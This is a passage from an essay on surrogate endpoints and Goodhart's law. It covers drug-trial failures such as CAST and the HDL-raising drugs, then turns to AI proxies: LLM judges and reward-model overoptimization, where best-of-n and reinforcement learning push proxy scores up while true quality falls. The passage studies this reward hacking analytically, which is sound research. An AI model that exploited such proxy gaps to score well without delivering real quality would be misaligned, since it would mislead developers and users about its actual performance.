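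In HIV, the successful surrogate was viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. Buyse and colleagues noted in 2000 that viral load, together with CD4 counts, had replaced illness and death as the measure of success in AIDS trials. The CD4 count alone is a weak surrogate, according to Dawoud and colleagues. Two later trials, ESPRIT and SILCAAT, tested it directly by giving interleukin-2, an immune-system protein, to people already taking HIV drugs. Their CD4 counts rose, but they had about as many serious illnesses and deaths as people who took HIV drugs alone.

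Progression-free survival was a very poor predictor of overall survival in the BELLINI trial of venetoclax, a drug already used for other blood cancers. The trial enrolled 291 people with multiple myeloma, a cancer of bone marrow cells, whose earlier treatment had stopped working. Everyone took two standard drugs; two-thirds also took venetoclax and the rest took a placebo. The median time to progression or death was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 months with placebo. But in an early analysis, 41 of the 194 venetoclax patients had died (21 per cent), compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo (11 per cent). Some of the deaths were from infections.

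Progression-free survival counts both progression and death. It improved even though deaths nearly doubled, because many more patients got worse than died, and a large delay in progression outweighed the extra deaths.

These cases differ partly in how close the marker is to the cause of the disease. HIV destroys CD4 cells, so a drug that removes the virus stops the damage, whereas interleukin-2 raises the cell count without removing the virus. This difference does not explain the myeloma result, because a growing cancer is also close to what kills patients. Venetoclax seems to have controlled the cancer but killed patients in some other way, which would be an off-target effect.

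That kind of failure can happen with LDL cholesterol too. Torcetrapib lowered LDL, but patients who took it had more cardiovascular events. LDL and viral load do have a long record of success with drugs whose side effects differed and were usually small compared with the benefit. Doctors can reasonably expect a new LDL-lowering drug to help, but only a trial that counts deaths can show whether it is also toxic.

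### When the drugs change

In advanced colorectal cancer, a surrogate that had predicted survival effects well later predicted them poorly. In ten trials from when most patients received fluorouracil-based chemotherapy, the R² between effects on progression-free survival and effects on overall survival was 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, it was 0.46 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.68). Some of the newer drugs worked by different mechanisms, and patients whose cancer progressed had more effective treatments available. The earlier R² may also have been too high, because it depended heavily on one trial with 150 patients.

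Buyse and colleagues had warned in 2008 that their thresholds might not apply to antibody drugs, which act differently from chemotherapy. Belin, Tan and colleagues say in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (2020) that researchers must validate the surrogate again for each disease and each type of treatment. This greatly reduces the surrogate's value, because the first drug with a new mechanism has no earlier trials of similar drugs to validate it. In 2000, Buyse and colleagues called it a "leap of faith" to assume that an old relationship will hold for a new treatment, and thought this assumption had to rest mainly on biology.

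A high trial-level R² is most reliable for drugs that resemble those already tested. The prediction interval does not account for the risk that a new drug is a different kind of drug.

### Approving drugs before survival data arrive

The FDA's accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992 during the AIDS crisis, lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases if the drugs improve a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails.

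*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years, counting a drug twice if it was approved for two cancers. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were undecided. Only 20 had shown longer survival or better quality of life, and 19 had not. Conversions outnumber proven benefits because the FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation. Among 48 conversions from 2013 to 2023, 19 relied on overall survival and 28 on progression or tumour response, and one followed a negative trial.

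More recent counts look similar. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes a 2025 study of 50 accelerated approvals outside cancer since 2013. The FDA had converted 19 to full approval, 10 of them based on surrogates, while 3 had been withdrawn and 28 were still pending. For cancer, BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026) reports 124 conversions and 31 withdrawals since the programme began. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) reports that 25 of those withdrawals have come since 2020.

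A drug that loses its approval can still be useful. AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology* reports that the myeloma drug belantamab mafodotin lost its approval after a trial found it no better than existing treatments. The FDA approved it again in late 2025 as part of a combination that had beaten standard treatment. Other drugs turn out to be dangerous. In March 2026, OncLive's *The OncFive* reported that Ipsen would withdraw tazemetostat for a lymphoma and a rare sarcoma because a trial had found that the risk of new blood cancers outweighed the benefit.

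Regulators have become somewhat stricter. In draft guidance issued between 2023 and 2025, FDA says it expects the confirmatory trial to be under way when it grants approval. The agency still has no numerical threshold for accepting a surrogate. In its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, FDA says it decides case by case, partly according to how the drug works, and warns companies not to assume that a surrogate accepted in one setting will be accepted in another.

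The argument for early approval is strongest when patients will die before a survival trial can finish. Dawoud and colleagues cite an estimate that using surrogates shortens cancer drug development by about 11 months. The time saved can be very valuable when the surrogate is good, as it was for HIV drugs. Requiring proof of a survival benefit first would also delay the drugs that work.

Critics answer that patients and doctors easily assume a better scan means a longer life. The FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed progression, and revoked the approval in 2011 after trials found no gain in survival. The Federation of American Scientists cites eteplirsen, which the FDA approved in 2016 for a fatal muscle disease after a small trial found a slight rise in a muscle protein. No completed study has confirmed that it helps patients. The federation also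 points out that companies have little reason to pay for research that might discredit their own surrogate.

Dawoud and colleagues propose restricting surrogates to chronic diseases in which a trial of the true outcome would take too long, and letting patients with no other options take experimental drugs before approval. That seems a reasonable compromise for most drugs, though such access usually reaches fewer people than approval does. In the cohort that Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed, about half of the approvals with results had a proven benefit. Patients who took one of those drugs early therefore had roughly even odds that it would later be shown to help, and they could not tell from the surrogate result whether it would.

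## Which label fits the failures: invalid proxy, causal Goodhart or a harmful drug

The failed drugs need different labels. Encainide, flecainide and torcetrapib were harmful drugs, regardless of how one classifies their markers. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib are the clearest cases of causal Goodhart, because they raised HDL cholesterol without benefiting patients. Torcetrapib was probably a case of causal Goodhart too. Extra heartbeats and HDL cholesterol both predicted survival before anyone tried to change them, so neither was an invalid proxy in the strict sense. But some writers use "invalid" more broadly, and two standard texts on Goodhart's law give different definitions of its causal form, so people who agree about every trial result can still disagree about the label.

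### Two definitions of causal Goodhart

*Goodhart Taxonomy* defines causal Goodhart as any failure that occurs because the proxy does not cause the goal, whether the goal causes the proxy or a third factor causes both. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that tall people are good at basketball and starts practising basketball.

Garrabrant identifies causal Goodhart by asking whether the failure would disappear if one only sampled cases with a high proxy value. Someone who needs to find tall people quickly can safely go to a basketball club, because choosing good players changes nobody's height or skill. Choosing between computer programs by their test scores is also safe from causal Goodhart, because the choice does not affect how well a program works.

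In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant gave a narrower definition. They describe a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. The effect is causal if the collapse results from an action by the "regulator", their word for whoever is using the proxy. They list three ways this can happen:

- Shared-cause intervention. Students who do well on one test tend to do well on another, partly because both reward general test-taking skill. A teacher trains that skill, and afterwards a student's score on one test is a poorer guide to the other.
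- Intermediary intervention. The goal affects the proxy through something in between, and the regulator changes the thing in between. Paracetamol does this when it lowers a fever. The thermometer reading improves, but the infection may be as bad as before.
- Metric manipulation. The regulator changes the proxy and nothing else, like a teacher who alters the grades.

An intervention on a shared cause can count as causal Goodhart even when it succeeds. Suppose that test-taking skill accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in each of two test scores, so the scores have a correlation of 0.8. If training raises everyone's skill but halves the spread between students, the variance due to skill falls to a quarter of its old value and the correlation drops to 0.5, even though every student may now do better on both tests.

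A failure can also occur when the regulator has misunderstood nothing. For example, a company can start with an accurate map of wind speeds, then build windmills that slow the wind enough to make the map wrong.

Manheim and Garrabrant separately treat the case of an "ignored shared cause", in which the regulator believes that the metric affects the goal but something else drives both. They say that selecting on the basis of this mistake can lead to regressional or extremal Goodhart, but not causal Goodhart. In a later post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim also limits causal Goodhart to actions that change the causal structure, which excludes mistaken causal models. His example is a campaign to kill birds that eat crops, which goes wrong because the birds were also eating other pests.

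### How one HDL trial changes category

Dalcetrapib is the simplest drug to classify because it raised HDL cholesterol by about a third, changed little else and did not reduce heart attacks or strokes. If good general health produces both high HDL cholesterol and clean arteries, and HDL cholesterol itself does nothing, then the trial is a case of causal Goodhart by the 2017 definition. The correlation would not be causal, so raising HDL cholesterol would not help patients, but a doctor could still use naturally high HDL cholesterol to pick out people who tend to have clean arteries.

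The 2018 paper doesn't make clear whether the dalcetrapib trial counts as causal Goodhart. Cardiologists had overlooked a shared cause, which suggests that it doesn't. But the paper excludes overlooked shared causes in cases where the regulator selects, and the trial was an intervention. A drug that shifts the HDL reading and nothing else looks like metric manipulation, which the paper counts as causal Goodhart however the goal and the metric were originally related. The wording of Manheim's later post would exclude the trial, because dalcetrapib did not change how HDL cholesterol relates to heart disease, and cardiologists had misjudged that relationship before they gave anyone the drug.

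It is also unclear whether the correlation between HDL cholesterol and heart attacks collapsed. If a drug adds 15 mg/dL to everybody's HDL without changing their risk of a heart attack, the patients who started with the highest readings still have the highest readings and the fewest heart attacks. The correlation among treated patients is as strong as before. But a treated patient with a reading of 60 now has the risk of an untreated person with a reading of 45, and researchers can see this only by comparing the two groups.

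The 2017 definition is therefore more useful for drug trials, since it depends on what happened to the outcome, not to the correlation. Two later papers also use it, even though they cite the 2018 paper. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal Goodhart as a non-causal relationship in which intervening on the proxy may not affect the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, gives the broad definition with the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

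*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) departs from both texts by describing causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart that can arise through selection. In its example, an AI system's longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long, but selecting by length then produces long answers that are no better. This conflicts with Garrabrant's test, because picking the longest of a set of existing answers should still favor informative ones on average. The failure he had in mind requires making answers longer without making them more informative.

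*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) does not model intervention. It represents optimization by selecting cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold. This can describe people who naturally have very high HDL cholesterol, but not the effect of a drug that raises it.

### Three questions about each case

Garrabrant's sampling test separates causal Goodhart from the other three types in the taxonomy, as it was designed to do, but it cannot separate causal Goodhart from an ordinary toxic drug. If doctors only picked out people with high HDL cholesterol and gave nobody torcetrapib, the drug's side effects would disappear, just as a causal Goodhart failure would. To tell the two apart, one also needs to know whether changing the marker by other means helps patients, and whether the drug did harm by a route that bypasses the marker.

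| Case | Did the marker predict before intervention? | Does changing it by other means help? | Did the drug do harm by another route? | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra heartbeats (encainide, flecainide) | Yes, partly because of heart damage | Unclear | Almost certainly | Harmful drugs; causal Goodhart possible |
| Torcetrapib | Yes | Apparently not | Very probably | Harmful drug and causal Goodhart |
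| Dalcetrapib, evacetrapib | Yes | Apparently not | No clear sign | Causal Goodhart (2017 definition) |
| Niacin | Yes | Apparently not | Possibly | Causal Goodhart, or a harm that hid a small benefit |
| Very high natural HDL cholesterol | The link reverses at this level | Does not apply | No drug involved | Extremal Goodhart |

Raising HDL cholesterol apparently doesn't protect people, judging by the whole set of HDL drugs and the inherited variants that raise it. The evidence on extra heartbeats is harder to interpret. *Effects of Prophylactic Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Teo, Yusuf and Furberg, 1993) pooled 138 trials with about 98,000 patients and sorted the drugs into the four standard classes. Class I consists of sodium-channel blockers such as encainide and flecainide.

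| Type of drug | Trials | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium-channel blockers (class I) | 51 | 1.14 (1.01–1.28) |
| Beta-blockers (class II) | 55 | 0.81 (0.75–0.87) |
| Amiodarone (class III) | 8 | 0.71 (0.51–0.97) |
| Calcium-channel blockers (class IV) | 24 | 1.04 (0.95–1.14) |

Amiodarone suppresses extra beats well, and patients who took it did not die more often, so suppression itself is unlikely to have killed the patients in CAST. It is less clear whether suppression saves anyone. The amiodarone figure comes from fewer than 1,600 patients, and larger trials soon made it look optimistic. In the Canadian trial CAMIAT, which enrolled 1,202 heart attack survivors with frequent or repetitive extra beats, amiodarone halved the rate of arrhythmic death or resuscitated fibrillation. Overall mortality was 21 per cent lower, a difference that chance could explain.

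CHF-STAT tested amiodarone in 674 patients with heart failure, at least ten extra beats an hour and an ejection fraction below 40 per cent (American College of Cardiology, *Amiodarone in Patients with Congestive Heart Failure and Asymptomatic Ventricular Arrhythmia*, 2010). The drug suppressed the arrhythmias and raised the average ejection fraction by 42 per cent in two years, yet the patients lived no longer than those on placebo. This result is harder to reconcile with the original theory than CAST's, because both the marker and the strength of the heart had improved.

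Beta-blockers save lives, but their effect on the marker may not contribute to this benefit. *Effect of beta-blocking therapy on outcome in the Multicenter UnSustained Tachycardia Trial* (2002) examined 2,096 patients with coronary disease, weak hearts and short runs of rapid beats. The survival advantage of those on beta-blockers did not appear to come from an effect on arrhythmias. The trial did not assign beta-blockers at random, so healthier patients may have been more likely to get them.

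The sampling test gives the opposite result for naturally very high HDL cholesterol, where the proxy fails under selection alone. An insurer who offered its best rates to customers with readings above 90 mg/dL would lose money on them without changing anyone's cholesterol, so this failure is extremal Goodhart.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two kinds, and HDL cholesterol could be an example of either. In "model insufficiency", a simple rule fitted to ordinary cases becomes less accurate at extreme values. In a "change in regime", a different process produces the extreme values. The rare SCARB1 variant, which raises HDL cholesterol by preventing the liver from removing it, would be a change in regime. In a similar example from Garrabrant, a pituitary disorder made Robert Wadlow the tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, but also left him in leg braces with little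 feeling in his feet, so he would have struggled to play basketball.

### A claim that was false from the start

Doctors prescribed flecainide because they expected that suppressing extra heartbeats would reduce deaths, not merely because extra beats predicted death. The American College of Cardiology describes CAST's hypothesis the same way, as the claim that suppressing the arrhythmias "would decrease mortality during long-term follow-up." If suppressing them has no such effect, the hypothesis was already false before doctors prescribed the drug, and the trial only exposed the error.

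The genetic evidence makes this argument particularly strong for HDL cholesterol. People with the LIPG variant had higher HDL cholesterol without ever taking a drug to raise it, yet they had no detectable protection. So the causal link was already missing in the untreated population, but cardiologists had not yet found a way to look for it.

Manheim supports this view when he calls a metric invalid if it has no causal relationship to the goal. So does Mateusz in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. Mateusz distinguishes models that were wrong when they were learned from models that later went out of date and models that became wrong because the person using them interfered. HDL cholesterol seems to belong in the first group. Mateusz classes the protein plaques of Alzheimer's disease as a mistake about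 causal structure, since drug developers may have mistaken a symptom for a cause.

Mateusz also doubts that an intervention can ever change a causal structure in the strict sense. If it seems to, the diagram must have left something out. A complete diagram for the windmills would have an arrow from the number of windmills to the speed of the wind, and the company would have planned for it. If that is right, even the narrow version of causal Goodhart covers only models that were incomplete from the start.

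The label "never valid" also stops people from treating a predictor as a target. A deputy director of the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, recalled CAST in an article that described extra beats as a "biomarker" or "surrogate endpoint" of increased risk, as if the two terms meant the same thing. Cohort studies had shown that the beats were a biomarker, but nobody had shown that they were also a surrogate endpoint.

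But Manheim's standard has weaker support than it appears to. He bases it on a 2004 paper by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who hold that a measurement is valid if the thing one wants to measure causes the reading. A thermometer is valid in that sense because the temperature of the room moves the mercury, and it remains valid even though heating it with a match will not warm the room. Borsboom's definition requires the goal to affect the measure, whereas doctors who raise HDL cholesterol need the measure to affect the goal, and a marker can meet either condition without the other.

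The evidence is also uneven. "False from the start" reasonably summarizes what the drug trials and genetic studies found for HDL cholesterol, but it goes too far for extra heartbeats. The CAST *Preliminary report* described the beats as a risk factor for sudden death but said it was unknown whether antiarrhythmic treatment reduced the risk. Even after the amiodarone trials, it is still unknown whether suppressing the beats in itself reduces that risk.

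### A failure that needed an intervention

An insurer who charged people with low HDL cholesterol more for life cover in the 1980s was using the marker correctly, and would be today. The marker failed only when doctors raised it. A defender of the causal Goodhart label can argue that "never valid" ignores this difference between predicting risk and trying to lower it, and so loses the practical advice to keep using HDL to estimate risk but stop paying for drugs that raise it.

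The label also implies that if a correlation is not causal, changing the marker should have no effect on the outcome. The results for dalcetrapib and evacetrapib were close to that. But a non-causal correlation would not explain extra deaths, so the label cannot fully explain CAST or torcetrapib.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart does not deserve the name, because the proxy was imperfect to begin with and gets no worse. It prefers a definition that requires optimization to fail by more than the ordinary scatter between proxy and outcome would explain. Dalcetrapib meets that definition. HDL cholesterol predicts heart disease in untreated people as well as it ever did, but it is a worse guide to patients on the drug. Anyone who read a dalcetrapib patient's new HDL level as if it were natural would underestimate the risk, by more than the ordinary scatter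 would explain.

Definitions that require the goal to get worse do exclude it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reserves the term for cases in which optimizing the proxy helps at first and then starts to hurt. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses "proxy failure" for cases in which true value eventually falls as someone maximizes the proxy. In his example, a university department rewards the number of publications, and research improves for a while before staff start sending journals many variations on the same paper.

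Dalcetrapib fits neither definition, because patients on it got neither better nor worse. Torcetrapib meets Neth's requirement that true value fall, but there is no evidence that it helped anyone first. These definitions suit proxies that leave out part of what people value, so that effort spent on the proxy comes at the expense of the rest. Neth separates such proxies from ones that are merely correlated with the goal, as HDL cholesterol is. A drug can raise HDL without using up anything else that patients need. When a merely correlated proxy fails, improving it usually has no effect on the goal, so a definition that excludes this outcome will miss most of the HDL trials.

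### What one toxic drug can show

A trial measures only a drug's total effect, which combines its effect through the marker with its effects by every other route. Torcetrapib's total effect in the ILLUMINATE trial was harmful, which is compatible with HDL cholesterol being protective, harmful or irrelevant. The trial alone therefore justified concluding that torcetrapib was a bad drug, but it left the role of HDL cholesterol open.

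A harmful drug doesn't by itself discredit the marker it improved, but lists of failed surrogates tend to obscure this. A table in Healthy Skepticism's *International News* puts torcetrapib next to encainide and flecainide, as drugs that improved a surrogate and made a hard outcome worse. But it gives torcetrapib's surrogate as lower cholesterol, not higher HDL cholesterol. It also includes doxazosin, which lowered blood pressure and increased heart failure. Cardiologists rightly don't count torcetrapib as evidence against lowering LDL cholesterol, or doxazosin as evidence against lowering blood pressure, because many other drugs have moved those markers and helped patients.

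The case against HDL cholesterol as a surrogate comes from drugs such as dalcetrapib, whose failure is better evidence about the marker than torcetrapib's. Dalcetrapib had no known side effect large enough to matter, so its near-zero total effect is a fair estimate of its effect through HDL cholesterol.

With encainide and flecainide, it makes more sense to blame the method of suppressing extra beats than the two particular compounds. Chemists could keep torcetrapib's effect on CETP and remove its effect on aldosterone, as later CETP inhibitors showed. If the leading explanation of CAST is correct, they could not do the same for a sodium-channel blocker, because slowing the electrical impulse both suppresses extra beats and lets impulses circulate around damaged muscle. The change in the marker, fewer extra beats, does not cause the harm, but the same action on the heart produces both. This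 fits the raised odds of death that Teo and colleagues found for class I drugs as a group.

CAST is thus a weaker example of causal Goodhart than its fame suggests. It showed that a drug can improve a marker and still kill patients, but nobody has yet shown that the link between extra heartbeats and death was not causal. Dalcetrapib is a much better example, though it is little known outside cardiology.

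### Valid for which use

Under the 2017 definition, every case of causal Goodhart involves a proxy that does not cause the goal. If all such proxies are invalid from the start, as Manheim's standard of validity implies, then every case of causal Goodhart is also a case of an invalid proxy, and the term "causal Goodhart" adds nothing.

The 2018 definition is not redundant, because it also covers relationships that were sound until somebody acted. One of Manheim's examples can be read that way. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions they ask. Asking questions may really have helped students learn, until the grade gave them a reason to ask pointless ones. But the HDL trials fit this narrower definition awkwardly and may fall outside it. The broad definition includes them but looks redundant.

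A marker is valid or invalid only for a particular use and, if that use is judging treatments, for a particular class of interventions. In people with HIV, for example, drugs that suppress the virus raise the CD4 count and save lives, whereas interleukin-2 raised the count without preventing deaths. Whether the CD4 count is a valid marker therefore depends on what is raising it.

On this view, HDL cholesterol is valid for estimating an untreated person's risk within the usual range, but not for judging drugs that block CETP. It might be a fair guide to whether an exercise programme is working, if exercise raises HDL cholesterol and protects the heart in some other way. Causal Goodhart then describes a proxy that is valid for selection but fails under an intervention. An invalid proxy in the strict sense is a poor guide even for selection, as total fat intake is for choosing a healthy diet.

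Statisticians who work on surrogates already reason in much this way. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) examines models that predict illness from cheap measurements such as electrocardiograms, and warns that a good surrogate needs different properties from a good predictor. These models learn from untreated patients, sometimes by an unclear mechanism, and a drug could shift their scores without affecting the disease. Li and Wei note that a marker may work for a group of cancer patients as a whole but much less well in those whose tumours have a particular molecular make-up, so the description must also specify the population. Liu and colleagues' method applies the same idea by checking whether a marker stays aligned with patients' benefit across a range of possibilities that the researcher has to specify.

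If validity is relative to a class of treatments, supporters can rescue any marker by narrowing the class. After each failed trial, they could say that HDL cholesterol is still a valid target for treatments that raise it "in the right way". No result could refute that unless someone had specified the right way beforehand. "Drugs that block CETP" is an acceptable class because a chemist can tell whether a new compound belongs to it before any patient takes it. "Drugs that raise the kind of HDL that protects" won't be acceptable until there is a test for that kind of HDL.

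The defenders of "never valid" are also right about the burden of proof. In 1987 cardiologists had good evidence that counting extra beats identified patients at risk, but no trial had shown that suppressing the beats with any class of drug saved lives. They could not have known that encainide and flecainide would kill people, but they could have known that their evidence did not validate the count as a measure of whether a drug worked.

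## Experiments on whether AI proxies predict the intended result

AI developers need to know whether a change that improves a proxy also improves what the proxy stands for. Cardiologists lacked this kind of evidence in 1987. Researchers have found that a proxy can rate existing answers accurately and still poorly predict whether changing the system will help. Some of the proxies they tested were unsuitable before anyone optimized against them, but the reward models that companies use to train chatbots generally tracked the goal at first and failed only under heavy optimization.

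### Each product change as a trial

Companies that run chatbots change them often, for example by rewording their instructions or replacing the underlying model. The most reliable way to find out whether a change helps is an A/B test, a randomized trial in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. Because A/B tests are slow, companies also run offline evaluations, in which both versions answer the same questions and another language model, called a judge, grades the answers. If the new version gets better grades, the company may release it without an A/B test.

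Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when that is safe. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, borrows the method that Buyse and colleagues developed for drug trials and treats each product change as one trial. The marks are useful for release decisions only if a change's effect on them predicts its effect on users, across many similar changes. Schultzberg separates this claim from three others that people also call validity:

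| What the claim concerns | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| A single output | The judge's mark and a person's mark for the same answer |
| A ranking of models | The order on a benchmark and the order people prefer |
| An individual user | The proxy and the outcome for the same user, as in the Prentice criterion |
| An intervention | The change in the proxy and the change in the outcome, across many interventions |

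Companies usually have evidence about single outputs or rankings of models, but a decision to release a change depends on the claim about interventions.

Schultzberg proves that the Prentice criterion and trial-level association can each hold without the other. For example, suppose that every change raises the proxy by 1 or 2 points and affects users only through the proxy, so the Prentice criterion holds in every A/B test. A higher proxy value improves the outcome in half of the tests and worsens it in the other half, and each change moves the outcome by 1 point regardless of how much it moved the proxy. A developer who knows that a change raised the proxy by 2 points therefore can't tell whether it helped.

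A proxy can also fail the Prentice criterion and still be an excellent guide to which changes to release. Suppose every change raises the proxy and the outcome by the same amount, but each user's proxy reading also contains random noise. Within a single A/B test, a user's reading is only a rough sign of what the change did, so knowing which version the user had still helps predict their outcome, and the criterion fails.

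Even with a good proxy, many changes still need an A/B test. In a hypothetical example about a customer-support chatbot, effects on an AI judge's scores predict 60 per cent of the variation in effects on users (a trial-level R² of 0.6). Under Schultzberg's rule, the company releases a change if the probability that it does not help users is at most 10 per cent, and drops it if the probability that it helps is at most 10 per cent. The company can therefore release changes that gain at least 2.94 points and drop those that lose more than 3.02. About 80 per cent of changes fall in between and need an A/B test. With an R² of 0.9, 57 per cent would still need one.

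Sampling noise can make a good proxy look weak. If noise made up a fifth of the variance in the measured effects on marks and half of the variance in the measured effects on users, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.24. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known noise.

Mixing different kinds of change can make a useless proxy look good. Suppose the judge's marks do not predict the outcome among changes to the instructions or among replacements of the model. If instruction changes tend to worsen both the marks and the outcome, and model replacements tend to improve both, the combined data will show a strong association. In Schultzberg's example, R² is zero within each group and 0.81 in the pooled data.

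### How a slightly biased judge can reverse a result

An offline evaluation can also go wrong because the judge's error rates differ between the two versions. Suppose the old version answers 63 per cent of questions correctly and the new one 65 per cent. The judge passes 90 per cent of the old version's correct answers and 5 per cent of its incorrect ones, so the old version's pass rate is 58.55 per cent (0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37). With the same error rates, the new version would score 60.25 per cent, and the measured gain of 1.7 points would be close to the true gain of 2.0.

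Now suppose the judge passes only 87 per cent of the new version's correct answers, perhaps because they are in an unfamiliar style. The new version's pass rate falls to 58.30 per cent, so a true gain of 2.0 points is measured as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more questions would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

This is a worked example, so it does not show how often judges make such errors. But a single change in the style of the answers is enough to cause the failure, even if no one optimizes against the judge. Similarly, a drug can interfere with a laboratory test and distort the reading without changing the patient's condition.

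### A judge's ratings and 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole method on public data from Upworthy, a website that had tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge and rated each headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get. Schultzberg compared the change in that rating with the change in the share of readers who clicked, for 183 pairs of headlines, each from a separate test.

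The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise made up only about 7 per cent of the variance in the rating changes and 26 per cent of the variance in the click changes, so it was not the main reason the R² was low. Under the rule, a new headline could skip a live test only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes needed a live test.

However, the judge scored how informative the headlines were, while the outcome was clicks. A headline that gives away the point of an article may leave readers with less reason to open it. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a judge would predict clicks if it rated how tempting a headline was. The 183 pairs also covered ten kinds of change, with only 9 to 27 pairs of each kind, too few to show whether the ratings predicted clicks for some kinds.

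Nobody had written these headlines to please the judge, so the proxy failed to predict clicks before any optimization. It was an invalid proxy for clicks, though it may have measured clarity well.

Schultzberg also simulated a proxy that works at first but fails later, when developers find ways to raise the judge's marks without helping users. Improvements of more than 2 points on the evaluation then made the outcome worse. Under a rule meant to ensure that at most 10 per cent of releases failed to help users, 31 per cent now failed. The company kept running A/B tests on changes with middling marks, but monitoring those tests exposed the problem in only 1.7 per cent of the simulated runs. Most of the damage came from changes with high marks, which the company was releasing without A/B tests.

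### Reward models under heavy optimization

Researchers have run more experiments on reward models than on judges' marks. To build a reward model, a company asks people to compare pairs of answers and trains a model to predict which answer they will prefer. The company then trains its chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three OpenAI researchers measured what happens when optimization against a proxy goes too far. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score throughout.

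They optimized either with reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself, or with best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score closely followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the chosen answers differ from what the chatbot would normally write. α is the initial benefit of optimization, and β determines how quickly the benefit wears off. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of about 148 answers gives d = 2 and the highest possible gain, 1.0, while choosing the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gain of 0.75. The researchers chose the formula using data for up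 to 1,000 answers, and it also fitted a later experiment with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance, so they were nearly invalid from the start. Optimizing for the better proxies helped until it went too far. In the HDL trials, by contrast, raising the marker gave no clear benefit even at first.

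The fall under best-of-n sampling is also not causal Goodhart by Garrabrant's test, because the method only picks from answers the chatbot has already written. The OpenAI researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the highest-scoring answers are unlike those the reward model was trained on, so its scores for them are unreliable.

In a newer experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined how far developers can optimize with a given amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the number of candidate answers, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. This peak rose very slowly, in a nearly straight line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000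 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises that square root only from 2.5 to 3.6.

They also proved a limit in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the spread in true quality, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. While K is the smaller term, more optimization can help. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data contain too little information for further optimization to raise the limit, whatever method the developer uses.

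The limit shows how much a developer can gain, but it does not predict how far quality will fall if the developer continues past the peak. The shape of the curve is also uncertain, since a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (R² 0.990, compared with 0.992). Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold score. A company has no gold score, so in practice it would have to collect new human judgements to know when to stop. Both experiments also leave out the difference between the answers people prefer in a comparison and the answers that are good for them.

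### Benchmark accuracy and the chatbots trained on it

Companies usually choose between reward models by comparing their scores on a benchmark. The score is a proxy for how good a chatbot the reward model will produce. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this proxy with a new benchmark of 1,865 questions, most of which ask the reward model to pick the one correct answer from four.

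The benchmark predicted well how reward models would perform in best-of-n sampling. A chatbot wrote 16 answers to each question in a set of standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answers it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

The results were very different when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot averaged 54.1 across nine tests before training.

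| Reward models | Benchmark score | Chatbot's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that matched the chatbot | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on a different base model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on different kinds of question | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
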